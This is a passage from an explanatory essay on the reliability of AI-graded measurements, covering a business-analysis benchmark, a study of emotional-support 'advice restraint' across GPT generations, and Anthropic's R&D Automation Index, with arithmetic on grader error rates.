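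We can still be fairly confident that the true share of items met rose, because the measured rise is so large. Suppose, as in the earlier pass/fail example, that the grader passes 85% to 95% of items that an answer meets and 10% to 30% of those it doesn't. Even if the error rates differ between models, the true share must then have risen by at least 16 percentage points and could have risen by as much as 48. These ranges are hypothetical, and measuring the actual error rates would require human verdicts on GPT-4 Turbo's and GPT-5.4's answers.

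The apparent slowdown is harder to interpret. The last step, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, added only 2.3 points, which Patel and colleagues expect as scores approach the ceiling. Other leading models score about the same, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 88.0%. These models may be about equally good at business analysis, but it is also possible that the grader misses some correct points or that some checklist items require things a good answer could reasonably leave out. All three main models missed the same 6.2% of checklist items. Having people examine a sample of those items would help distinguish a real slowdown from a limit of the test.

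### A fall that the total hides

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in one part of a rubric. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, they tested how well 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, give emotional support. Each model had short conversations with a simulated user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. One dimension, advice restraint, rewards a model for listening, rather than rushing to solve the problem, when the user wants to be heard.

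From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17), the only fall of more than one point among 26 steps between neighboring generations. The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32, so a chart of the overall score would barely show the change. Advice restraint has one ninth of the weight in that average, so it accounts for 2.44 / 9 = 0.27 of the 0.32-point decline.

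GPT-5.4 then recovered 1.71 points. A line fitted to OpenAI's models would therefore slope downward much more steeply if the panel ended with GPT-5 than if it included GPT-5.4.

The researchers also told GPT-5 to reflect and validate feelings instead of giving advice unless the user asked for it. With Claude as the grader, its score for advice restraint rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. They conclude that GPT-5 could still hold back advice but didn't do so by default. Someone who tested only default prompts could easily have reported this change in behavior as a change in capability.

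The same test shows how much the size of an effect depends on the grader. GPT-5.4 measured the recovery at 1.67 points and GLM-5 at 1.50, less than half of Claude's figure. GPT-5 still improved under all three graders, with intervals that excluded zero. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to Claude's unusually low scores for GPT-5's default replies. If so, Claude probably also exaggerated the original fall of 2.44 points, because that figure compares the same kind of replies with GPT-4.1's.

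No human raters scored these conversations with the same rubric. On 64 real support conversations, the graders' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with the participants' ratings, and a measure that handles ties better gave only 0.15. The participants were rating their own conversations with human supporters, so these correlations are weak evidence of how people would compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.

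Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings can't serve as a standard because two people's judgments of such conversations correlate at only about 0.45. They instead check whether graders from different developers agree, whether the results replicate with other graders, and whether the grades reproduce a known order of models.

Low agreement between human raters makes single ratings noisy, but averages can still be precise. If any two raters correlate at 0.45, the average of 20 raters would correlate at about 0.94 with the average of another 20. Averaging doesn't resolve lasting disagreements between groups, such as cultures with different ideas of good support, so researchers could report each group's slope separately. Agreement between language models can't replace human ratings, because capable graders share some of their errors.

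The finding is still plausible. On a separate word-based measure, which doesn't depend on a grader's impression of quality, GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1. This supports the direction of the change but not the figure of 2.44.

### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

The last example tracks work inside a company instead of answers to a fixed set of tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company released the figure with three other measurements of the pace of AI development.

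Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index in which Anthropic rated AI's role in its work. The scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That month, more than 90% of work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

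This trend tracks Claude, and the grader is a related model, so any preference the grader has for its own model family could affect the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The press coverage does not establish whether people rated the same records or, if they did, how closely their ratings agreed with the grader's.

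The 26% is sensitive to small grading errors because it counts only the work above one threshold. Suppose the degree of automation across pieces of work follows a bell curve that matches the two August shares, 90% at AL3 or above and 26% at AL4. The true share at AL4 was then about 13% if the grader was a quarter of a level too lenient, or about 44% if it was a quarter of a level too harsh. Both figures are far above 1%, so an error of this size wouldn't erase the rise.

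The records also change as the work changes. By August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If agents document their contributions more thoroughly than people do, the records could increasingly overstate the agents' role as their number grows. The company may also have taken on kinds of work that are easier to automate, a problem that a fixed set of tasks avoids.

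Asking staff for their impressions might not solve the problem. METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on an earlier survey of model use. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

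For a more direct check, Anthropic could have several people rate a random sample of the records from each month, with the same precautions as for a calibration set. With 100 records from August, a share of 26% would have a 95% interval of about ±9 points, and another 100 from February would be enough to confirm a rise of this size. Outside raters would make the check more convincing, but they would need access to confidential work. The check would measure the grader's errors on the records, but not anything the records leave out.
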